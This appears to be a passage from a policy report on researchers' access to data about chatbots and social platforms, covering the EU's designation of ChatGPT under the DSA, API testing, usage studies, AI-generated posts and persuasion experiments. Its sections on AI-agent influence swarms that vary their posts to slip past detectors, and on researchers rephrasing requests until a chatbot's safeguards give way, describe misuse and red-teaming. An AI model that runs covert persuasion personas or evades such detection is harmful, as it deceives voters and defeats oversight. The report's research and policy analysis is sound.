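Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, calls this defensible, since the definition does not require a list of links and many people use ChatGPT as a search engine. But when lawmakers wrote the DSA, they had in mind services that pass on other people's content, and a chatbot also produces its own. Mast expects the Commission to designate other chatbots with similar search functions once they have enough users. A chatbot inside a social network may be treated differently. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is on X.

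ChatGPT passed the threshold of 45 million monthly EU users. OpenAI reported 159.1 million for the six months to March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. The latest figure in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* is 185.6 million for the six months to September, up 54% from 120.4 million a year earlier. These figures count only people who used ChatGPT's search features.

It is less clear whether the designation covers answers that ChatGPT writes without searching. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries. If the new duties applied only to answers that use search, they would exclude more than half of ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT would probably search to answer a question about last night's debate but might not for "Which party suits me?", even though that answer could matter more to a voter's choice.

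Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues narrowly that the designation covers ChatGPT's retrieval of information but not its chat function. The Commission set some precedent for this when it designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its private messages. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, give the best argument for a broader view. Article 34 requires a company to assess risks from its service and its "related systems", and the chat function could be one of those.

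Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that a model answering from its training data does the same job as a search engine. That is hard to reconcile with the law's wording, since such a model doesn't search any websites. The related-systems argument doesn't have this problem, and it also suits a product that can mix answers from training data and from web searches in one conversation.

#### When the duties begin

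Under Article 33(6), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a designated company's duties under the DSA apply from four months after the Commission notifies it. Four months from 31 August is the end of December, and the Commission's announcement gives January 2027. In early December 2026, researchers therefore cannot yet use Article 40 to obtain data from OpenAI. The news article *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the deadline at the end of November, although it also said OpenAI had four months to comply.

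The same timetable applies to Reddit, which the Commission designated as a very large platform on the same day. European researchers will gain a right to access Reddit's public data about two months before the company ends its public API in March.

### What Article 40 could reach at OpenAI

From January, researchers can ask the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, to order OpenAI to provide non-public data. A team studying an election might ask how many users in one country mentioned the election each day, how often ChatGPT searched the web before answering, and which news sites it cited. It might also request the results of OpenAI's own tests of the memory feature. OpenAI could provide most of this as totals that identify nobody.

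Conversations are more sensitive, because people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles. But an American lawsuit shows that a company can prepare a large sample for outsiders. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to the news publishers suing it for copyright infringement. OpenAI had objected on privacy grounds. The publishers' lawyers and experts work under a confidentiality order, and the secure environments available under the DSA could offer similar protection.

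A team that applies in the first week of January 2027 could wait until around the end of April for a decision if the regulator takes the full 80 working days. That would be too late to follow France's presidential election that spring as it happens. The team could still request records from the campaign period if OpenAI has kept them.

The scope of the right to public data is less clear at OpenAI. A narrow reading covers little more than the public directory of custom chatbots and the conversations users have published through a link.

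A broader reading of Article 40(12) would include the answers ChatGPT gives to anyone who asks. Verfassungsblog's *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (2025) describes the article as letting researchers collect or scrape what services display in their public interfaces. The broader reading makes better sense for search engines, which the article expressly covers. A results page exists only after someone types a query, so excluding answers produced on request would leave researchers with very little data from search engines. The broader reading would not extend to other people's private chats. No court or regulator is known to have decided the question for chatbots.

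### AlgorithmWatch's request for Google's data

Google Search has been under the DSA since 2023, so researchers could ask about its AI features much earlier. AlgorithmWatch, the Berlin group that had abandoned its Instagram project after Facebook's warning, applied in late October 2025, in the first week that researchers could request non-public data. It wanted to know whether Google's AI Overviews were taking readers away from news sites.

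AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains the request. The group asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the summary. It had also found political errors in the summaries. In September, several that its testers received still named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor, months after he had left office. Summaries on political topics later became rarer in its tests, but the group could not tell whether Google was responding to a complaint or had changed something for another reason.

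An alliance of media and digital organisations that included AlgorithmWatch filed that complaint with the German regulator in September 2025, according to *German media groups file complaint against Google AI Overviews* (Brooker, 2025). *Google's AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU's DSA* (Ferrari, 2025) reports that Google sent the Commission a risk assessment before launching the summaries in the EU. AlgorithmWatch had not seen the details and hoped to check such assessments against Google's own data.

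Outside studies can only partly show how Google's AI summaries affect clicks on search results. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a Pew Research Center study by Chapekis and Lieb, which used the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, since Google tends to show them for questions that a short answer can settle, and people might have clicked less on those pages anyway. Google could measure the effect directly by hiding the summaries from a random group of users. If it has run such a test, the results would be among the most valuable data researchers could request.

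AlgorithmWatch does not appear to have received any data. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September 2026 that the group was "already using" its vetted access, but the press release they link to announces only that AlgorithmWatch was requesting the data. According to Bruns, coordinators had not yet approved any applications less than two weeks after that article. AlgorithmWatch applied through Germany, and it is not publicly known whether Ireland has refused the application or is still considering it, or whether the group has withdrawn it.

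This was the group's second attempt. On 17 February 2024, the day the access rules were originally due to take effect, it had asked for data on chatbots and the European Parliament elections. It then waited 20 months for the procedure to open.

Google's competitors may get similar data sooner. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission specified how Google must share anonymised search data with rival search engines, including chatbots with search functions, under the Digital Markets Act (for background, see the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*). The duty covers queries and clicks, which are close to what AlgorithmWatch requested. *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google has appealed and says the anonymisation is inadequate. If the Commission is right that companies can receive such data safely,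 privacy is a weak reason to refuse click totals to a vetted research group.

### Testing models through paid APIs

Without company records, researchers most often send test questions through the APIs that AI companies sell to software developers. A program can send thousands of questions overnight and save every answer. The companies allow this, but their apps can answer the same questions differently.

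| | Consumer app | Paid API |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The company adds its own | The researcher writes them |
| Memory of earlier chats | Often on | None unless the researcher supplies it |
| Web search | The system usually decides when to search | The researcher has to enable it |
| Model | The app may switch between models | The researcher names one |

Before the 2024 US election, the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between journalists and academics, put 26 questions about voting to five models through their APIs. Expert reviewers rated about half of the 130 answers inaccurate. Meta replied that its tested model, Llama 2, was meant for developers, so the public would not use it to ask election questions. The objection was partly fair, because the test showed what an app built on those models might tell voters but not what Meta's own assistant told them.

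Anthropic publishes the standing instructions for its Claude apps. These instructions do not apply to its API, so researchers can narrow the gap by copying them into each test. Memory is much harder to imitate because it contains whatever a real person has discussed over months. The Algorithms+Elections Project avoided this problem by using volunteers' own accounts, but few teams could have volunteers repeat every question 150 times.

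A sensible study would collect thousands of answers through the API to find rare failures, and a smaller sample from volunteers' accounts to check whether the app behaves the same way. Researchers should collect both in the same week and record the model's name and the date, since a company can update a chatbot without announcing it.

### Conversations that users share

Researchers can use test questions to learn what a chatbot can say, but not what people ask it. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered free access to the models behind ChatGPT in return for permission to publish the conversations. They collected a million conversations from about 200,000 internet addresses. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) contains another million conversations from a website where people try out and compare chatbots.

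Anyone can download these collections and check a published result against the text. But their users are an unusual group who found a free chatbot on a website for AI developers or enthusiasts and knew that others might read what they typed. People who wanted to discuss their vote in confidence had good reason to go elsewhere. The chatbots also had no memory of a user's earlier chats. Both collections began in 2023, when chatbots were far less capable and less widely used.

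Conversations that users publish by link are closer to ordinary use. In November 2025 *The Washington Post* analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared this way and the Internet Archive had preserved. People share answers they find funny, useful or shocking, so the sample cannot show how common any kind of conversation is. Using these conversations also raises an ethical problem, because some users may have meant a link for one friend and not realised that strangers could find it.

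Data donation could produce a better sample. ChatGPT users can export their history, and the file contains both sides of each conversation. If 1,000 people each donated a month of chats containing 200 conversations, and 1% of those concerned an election, researchers would have 2,000 election conversations from real accounts and could survey the same people about their views. Software that extracts only the election-related conversations on the donor's own computer would give people less reason to delete personal exchanges or decline to take part.

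### Usage studies by OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies can draw random samples from all their users, which no outsider can do. OpenAI's largest public study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), covers the period up to mid-2025, when about 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week. A language model sorted roughly 1.1 million conversations by topic, and no one on the team read them. The team tested this method by comparing the model's labels with human judgements on WildChat conversations. Seeking information rose from 14% to 24% of use in a year.

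The study doesn't report how much of that information was political. Its list of topics has separate entries for recipes and for products to buy, but none for elections or public affairs. OpenAI could find out by adding one category and running the classification again.

Anthropic reported in December 2024 that elections accounted for less than 0.5% of Claude's use that year, and just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. The figures come from Clio, a system that uses Claude to summarise conversations, groups similar ones, and shows employees descriptions of groups large enough to protect individuals' privacy. Claude's users do an unusual amount of programming, so the share for ChatGPT may be quite different.

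Outsiders can examine the methods in these studies and, where the companies release tables of results, redo the calculations. They cannot draw their own sample or check the labels against the original conversations. They also don't know which analyses a company ran and chose not to publish.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. The rate among political answers could be much higher, because most answers have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of answers were political, 0.01% of all answers would equal 1% of the political ones. At 18 billion messages a week, with one answer to each, the estimate would allow for up to 1.8 million biased answers every week. OpenAI described the test behind its estimate, which used about 500 questions, so researchers can try something similar. But they cannot check the estimate against real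 ChatGPT traffic or apply a different definition of bias to that traffic.

A company could allow such checks without releasing any conversations. Outside researchers would write the classification instructions, the company would run them on a random sample, and an independent auditor with access to the sample would verify the labels. Researchers would still have to rely on the auditor to confirm that the sample was random, but they could choose the question and publish the answer whatever it was.

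### What AI companies' terms allow

The companies' terms restrict researchers from testing the consumer apps with automated programs. OpenAI's consumer terms in force during 2025 forbade users to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". Anthropic's barred access by bots or scripts except through its API or with its permission. The simplest lawful way to ask thousands of questions is therefore through an API, but of the available methods this least resembles what the public uses.

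Both companies also restrict attempts to get around their safeguards. A researcher who rephrases a request until ChatGPT agrees to write a fake news report about a candidate may break OpenAI's rules, even if the purpose is to warn the company. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI is more flexible because it allows exceptions on educational or scientific grounds, but Google decides when to grant them.

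The companies have real reasons for these limits. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. Automated traffic also costs the companies money, and researchers probing for dangerous answers are hard to tell apart from people who intend harm. But the 22,500 queries in the election example are about 0.14% of the exchanges in that extraction campaign, so a volume limit could block extraction on that scale without excluding researchers.

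Companies can enforce their terms by closing accounts. In early 2024 the film artist Reid Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus showed that the image generator Midjourney could produce near-copies of film scenes. Midjourney banned Southen, then banned two more accounts he opened to finish the work.

OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes for outside researchers. In 2025 OpenAI's offered up to $1,000 in API credits, and Anthropic's offered free credits for work on AI safety and alignment. The credits help students and small groups pay for tests, but they do not provide usage records or automated access to the consumer apps, and each company chooses the recipients.

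### Proposals for a safe harbour

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed stronger protection for people who test AI systems in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Companies would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. They would also protect these researchers' accounts, either by letting universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance or by giving suspended researchers an independent appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. Many technology companies already made similar promises to people who looked for security flaws, but those promises often didn't cover tests for bias or false information.

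The main objection to promising researchers that their accounts won't be suspended is that anyone can claim to be a researcher. By the time a company discovers that a claim is false, it may already have supplied instructions for a weapon, so the promise could help the people its safeguards are meant to stop. Approving researchers in advance addresses much of this problem but excludes people whom no institution will vouch for. The objection is also weak for election research, most of which doesn't require dangerous answers. A team studying how ChatGPT describes two candidates only needs permission to ask ordinary questions many times.

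Progress so far has been voluntary. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for finding security flaws, published a standard pledge that AI companies can adopt to protect good-faith testing, but it binds only the companies that sign it. American law offers little further protection. The safe harbour in Senator Coons's proposal would cover only services that mainly host users' posts, and in October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt AI bias research from the federal ban on bypassing access controls. The US Copyright Office had advised that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control over accounts, which an exemption would not change.

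In Europe, the DSA may protect some researchers without a pledge. If answers that ChatGPT gives to any visitor count as public, then under the Commission's reasoning on X's scraping ban, OpenAI also could not enforce its ban on automated extraction against a qualifying team studying risks in the EU. OpenAI could argue that an answer produced for one user is private, and a team that wants to test this will have to wait until January.

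## What remains unmeasured about AI's influence on public debate

People use chatbots to write posts as well as to ask questions, but no large platform is known to publish the full share of its posts that AI generated or the full share of its accounts that are automated. Researchers also lack reliable figures on influence operations run by AI agents, chatbots' effect on opinion across a whole population, and changes in how platforms rank posts.

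### AI-generated posts and automated accounts

The best public figures come from companies that sell AI detectors. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that GPTZero's browser extension, which checks posts as users scroll, flagged 18% of posts as AI from July to October 2026. The share was 42% on LinkedIn, 25% on Facebook, 13% on X, and about 5% on Reddit and YouTube. GPTZero's rival Pangram flagged 13.8% of about a million posts longer than 50 words, according to *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026). *Machines in the Crowd* (2025) cites an earlier estimate for Reddit of about 2.5% of posts between January 2022 and July 2024.

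The overall percentages depend heavily on what the extensions' users read. LinkedIn accounted for a third of the posts in Pangram's sample but 62% of the posts Pangram flagged, which implies that it flagged about 26% of posts on LinkedIn and 8% elsewhere. At those rates, if LinkedIn had accounted for a tenth of the sample, the overall rate would have been about 10% instead of 13.8%. On Reddit, Pangram flagged 11.6% of top-level posts but only about 2% of replies, so the overall Reddit rate depends on the proportion of replies in the sample.

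Detector errors add to the uncertainty. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested an open version of Pangram's detector. It flagged 72% of the fully AI-written English texts in one benchmark. The team had tuned it so that it wrongly flagged only 1% of human-written benchmark texts, but it flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022, when language models had written almost nothing on the web.

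Suppose a researcher runs this detector on 100,000 posts, of which AI wrote 5%, and it makes errors at the same rates.

| | AI-written | Human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 3,600 | 4,275 | 7,875 |
| Not flagged | 1,400 | 90,725 | 92,125 |

The detector flags 7.9% of the posts, although the true share is 5%, and people wrote 54% of the posts it flags. Human-written posts are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces more flags than the AI-written posts do. The researcher can correct the total with a formula:

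true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With the right error rates, the estimated share is (0.07875 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045) = 0.05, or 5%. Using the benchmark's false-positive rate of 1% instead would give 9.7%, almost twice the true share.

Commercial detectors can do much better. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram's paid version flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022. With so few false positives, the main error would be missed AI text, which makes an estimate too low. But those pages had at least 500 characters, and detectors are weakest on short texts. X limits most users to 280 characters a post, or roughly 50 words, so Pangram's minimum length excludes most ordinary posts. The two companies' figures of 10% and 13% are a reasonable starting point for longer posts on X, but any figure for short posts is much less certain.

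Two random samples of a platform's posts would narrow the range. Researchers could run a detector on posts from 2019 to measure how often it flags human writing on that platform, then run it on current posts with their view counts. Visokay and colleagues used the first step on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and estimated that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%.

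Automated accounts are harder to count because AI-written text is poor evidence of automation. Many LinkedIn users post AI-written text under their own names, and a simple bot can repost human writing. Before Musk bought Twitter, the company told investors that fewer than 5% of its daily users were false or spam accounts. Musk disputed the figure, and outsiders could not reproduce it without the company's internal records. No recent independent estimate for X is known.

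### Influence operations run by AI agents

Older bot networks could often be detected because they posted the same text at the same time. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns that AI agents could avoid this. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying what they write. The agents adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

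For example, an operator might run 2,000 accounts that spend months discussing football or gardening before questioning an election result. Each would write in its own style and drop arguments that drew no response. Readers might mistake this for agreement among many independent people, and a detector that looks for similar accounts might miss them.

The paper by Schroeder and colleagues is mostly a forecast, and its claims about harm are conditional. It also cites evidence that large operations can fail. During Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. According to the paper, AI removes some of the limits on cost and speed that held back human-run operations. That is plausible, but producing posts more cheaply does not guarantee that more people will see them.

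There is no credible estimate of how many AI swarms exist or how many people they reach. Most of the public evidence comes from cases that companies choose to describe. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operation had used Claude to run more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X, and to decide when each would comment, like or share. None of the content went viral. Covert operations now reportedly also use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*).

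Outsiders cannot check such reports because no single company holds all the evidence. Anthropic can see the instructions an operator gives Claude, while X has the login data and the records of how many people saw the resulting posts. A researcher usually has none of this, and the accounts may be gone by the time a report appears. The number of reported cases also rises when companies look harder, so an increase does not prove that operations have become more common.

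If platforms and AI companies shared their lists of cases with researchers, the researchers could estimate how many operations both had missed. Suppose platforms found 40 operations, AI companies found 30, and 10 appeared on both lists. The platforms then found a third of the operations on the AI companies' list. If the two searches were independent, this suggests that the platforms found about a third of all operations, so the total would be about 120. With an overlap of 20, the estimated total would be 60. If companies tipped each other off, the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low. AI companies would also miss operators who run open models on their own computers.

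Even complete lists would leave some cases in doubt. *Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers usually cannot verify intent directly and that apparent coordination can arise spontaneously, as when thousands of people react to the same news. It recommends combining evidence about content, accounts and coordination, and asking whether the participants concealed their activity. Anonymity alone is weak evidence, because dissidents also have good reasons to stay anonymous.

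### Persuasion in one conversation and across a population

The evidence on persuasion is much stronger, because researchers can run experiments without a platform's help. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In one comparison, models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models just told to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point.

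Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, so these results do not apply directly to AI-written posts. The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce less accurate claims.

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Its advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

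Five to ten months later, AI's effect among participants who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

To estimate the effect on a population, researchers also need to know how many people have such conversations. This would be true even if a campaign's chatbot held one conversation with each person it reached and everyone responded as the participants did.

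| Share of voters reached | Average shift across all voters, immediately | Average shift after five to ten months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13 points | 0.02 points |
| 20% | 2.6 points | 0.4 points |

The experiments measured changes in how much people agreed with a policy, not how they voted. A rival campaign's chatbot could cancel part of the shift, and repeated conversations could increase it. The experiments also paid people to take part, and the median conversation in most of the 2026 experiments lasted 14 minutes. Few voters may choose to spend that long arguing with a campaign's chatbot, so how many voters use one could matter more than how persuasive it is.

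AI companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how many users discuss politics, how often and for how long, and how many of those conversations involve a chatbot instructed by its operator to persuade. Researchers would also need to know what the conversations replace. A voter who would otherwise have read a misleading leaflet may end up better informed after talking to a chatbot, even if the chatbot changes the voter's mind.

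Companies have some good reasons to withhold the conversations themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the 2026 experiments, bars researchers from sharing most of the transcripts, partly because they contain personal data. It also fears that someone could use transcripts labeled with changes in participants' opinions to train more persuasive models.

### Changes in feed ranking

Outsiders have several snapshots of X's ranking but no continuous record. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) examined Twitter's feed during the 2022 US midterm elections, just before major changes at the company. It found that the algorithm's effects on partisan skew and low-quality information were small compared with the differences between accounts that followed mainly left-leaning or right-leaning networks. Gauthier and colleagues' 2023 experiment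 and Ye and colleagues' 2024 sockpuppet audit used different methods and kinds of accounts, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between their results comes from changes in ranking.

X has published more of its ranking code than other large platforms. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the roughly 615,000 lines in X's 2025 release. They traced each decision in the finished feed back to the code and data behind it, and found 13 dead ends where the live system depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. For example, the code multiplies the score of posts from accounts a user does not follow by 0.75, but X can replace that number in the live system without changing the public code.

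The code released in 2025 also used Grok, the language model developed by Musk's company xAI, to label posts for moderation and ranking. Researchers could see where the labels entered the system, but not the instructions Grok received or the model itself. They therefore couldn't tell from the code whether Grok labelled one party's posts as spam more often than another's.

On 20 January 2026, X released code for a new system that, like earlier versions, ranks posts by predicted engagement but relies less on rules written by engineers. The trade publication PPC Land describes its ranking model as adapted from the design of Grok-1. The model uses a similar kind of neural network to predict engagement, rather than having a chatbot read each post and decide whether to promote it.

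Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* notes that the release omitted the training data and apparently the weights X gives to different kinds of engagement. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the institute, argues that a preference for extreme content can now arise in training without appearing in the code. Extreme posts attract more reactions, he says, so the model learns to promote them. This is plausible, but researchers would have to test the trained model to show that X's system works this way.

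An update in May made some testing possible. The release notes from xAI (2026) describe a pre-trained model and a program that runs the whole process from finding posts to ranking them. Researchers can feed it invented users and posts and compare the scores. They still cannot confirm whether X runs the same model on its live service, or reconstruct what it ran last year.

Platforms could measure long-term change by keeping a small random group of users on an old version of the algorithm. They could also run every new version on the same stored set of posts and users, and publish a dated summary of the differences. Bruns reports that researchers have asked the EU for historical and long-term data. The need for such data will grow if other companies follow X. Bekavac and Mayer quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that Meta is working on merging language models with the systems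 that recommend posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

### What outsiders can verify in the 2026 risk reports

Without these data, governments rely heavily on company statements to judge the risks of AI, detect incidents and decide which safeguards work. The DSA is supposed to make such statements more reliable by requiring very large platforms to assess their systemic risks every year and pay for an independent audit. Companies began publishing the 2026 documents in late November. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that generative AI, an emerging threat in the 2025 reports, had become a factor in every kind of harm in the 2026 reports.

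TikTok gave one of the few hard numbers, saying it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether this covered all the AI-generated videos on the platform. Outsiders also cannot work out what percentage of TikTok's videos were labelled, because it is unclear whether the count is worldwide or only European. Users post an estimated 269 million new videos worldwide each day, or about 98 billion a year, and the labelled videos would be less than 0.1% of that total. The true percentage would be higher if TikTok counted only European videos.

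The number of labelled videos also does not show what share of AI-generated videos TikTok has found, which could be nearly all of them or only a tenth. To estimate that share, an auditor would need a random sample of unlabelled videos and a reliable way to identify the AI-generated ones. Without such an audit, a rise in labels next year could mean more AI content, better detection or more users labelling their own videos.

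X's report shows how a company can describe a risk in a way that plays down its own role. The European Commission is investigating whether Grok generated sexually explicit images of people without their consent. X acknowledged that AI features can make such images cheaper to produce, but discussed them mainly as content that people make elsewhere and post on X. Outsiders can challenge that account because Grok posted images publicly and many people saw them. A similar claim about ranking would be much harder to challenge because ranking leaves no public trace.

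Auditors sometimes contradict the companies that pay them. FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing to verify every visitor's age and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub's refusal was open, so FTI did not have to measure a hidden effect. An auditor trying to determine whether a feed had changed an election would face the same scientific problems as everyone else.

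### What full access would not solve

Sceptics can fairly argue that campaigners for data access blame platforms for problems that come from the research itself. In a study of AI-generated web pages, Visokay and colleagues could download billions of pages for free, yet their main detector caught only 36% of AI-written text in a benchmark of languages other than English. Even if X gave researchers every post on its servers, they would still struggle to identify the ones that users had copied from a chatbot, and X may not know which ones they are either.

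The same study also shows why access helps. Without an archive that went back before 2022, the team would have had to rely on benchmarks, which understated the error rate.

Money also limits what researchers can measure. The team used Pangram's more accurate paid detector on only a small sample because the company charges by the word, and it ran its second detector only on English pages to save computing time. A university that wins access to a platform's records but cannot pay for computers and staff will learn little from them. Funding for shared detectors and test data would help several teams, including those that study platforms without permission.

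The hardest problem is establishing cause and effect. Suppose AI-generated posts changed a party's vote share by 0.2 percentage points, enough to decide a close election. An experiment would need about a million voters in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. Few outside teams could recruit so many people, and a platform that ran the experiment would be deliberately changing what two million voters saw before an election. The experiment might still miss part of the effect, because voters in the two groups would talk to each other.

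Access would help more with descriptive questions, such as how many people saw a bot network's posts or when X changed its ranking. The platform already has most of those answers in its records, so researchers with access could report them without running an experiment.
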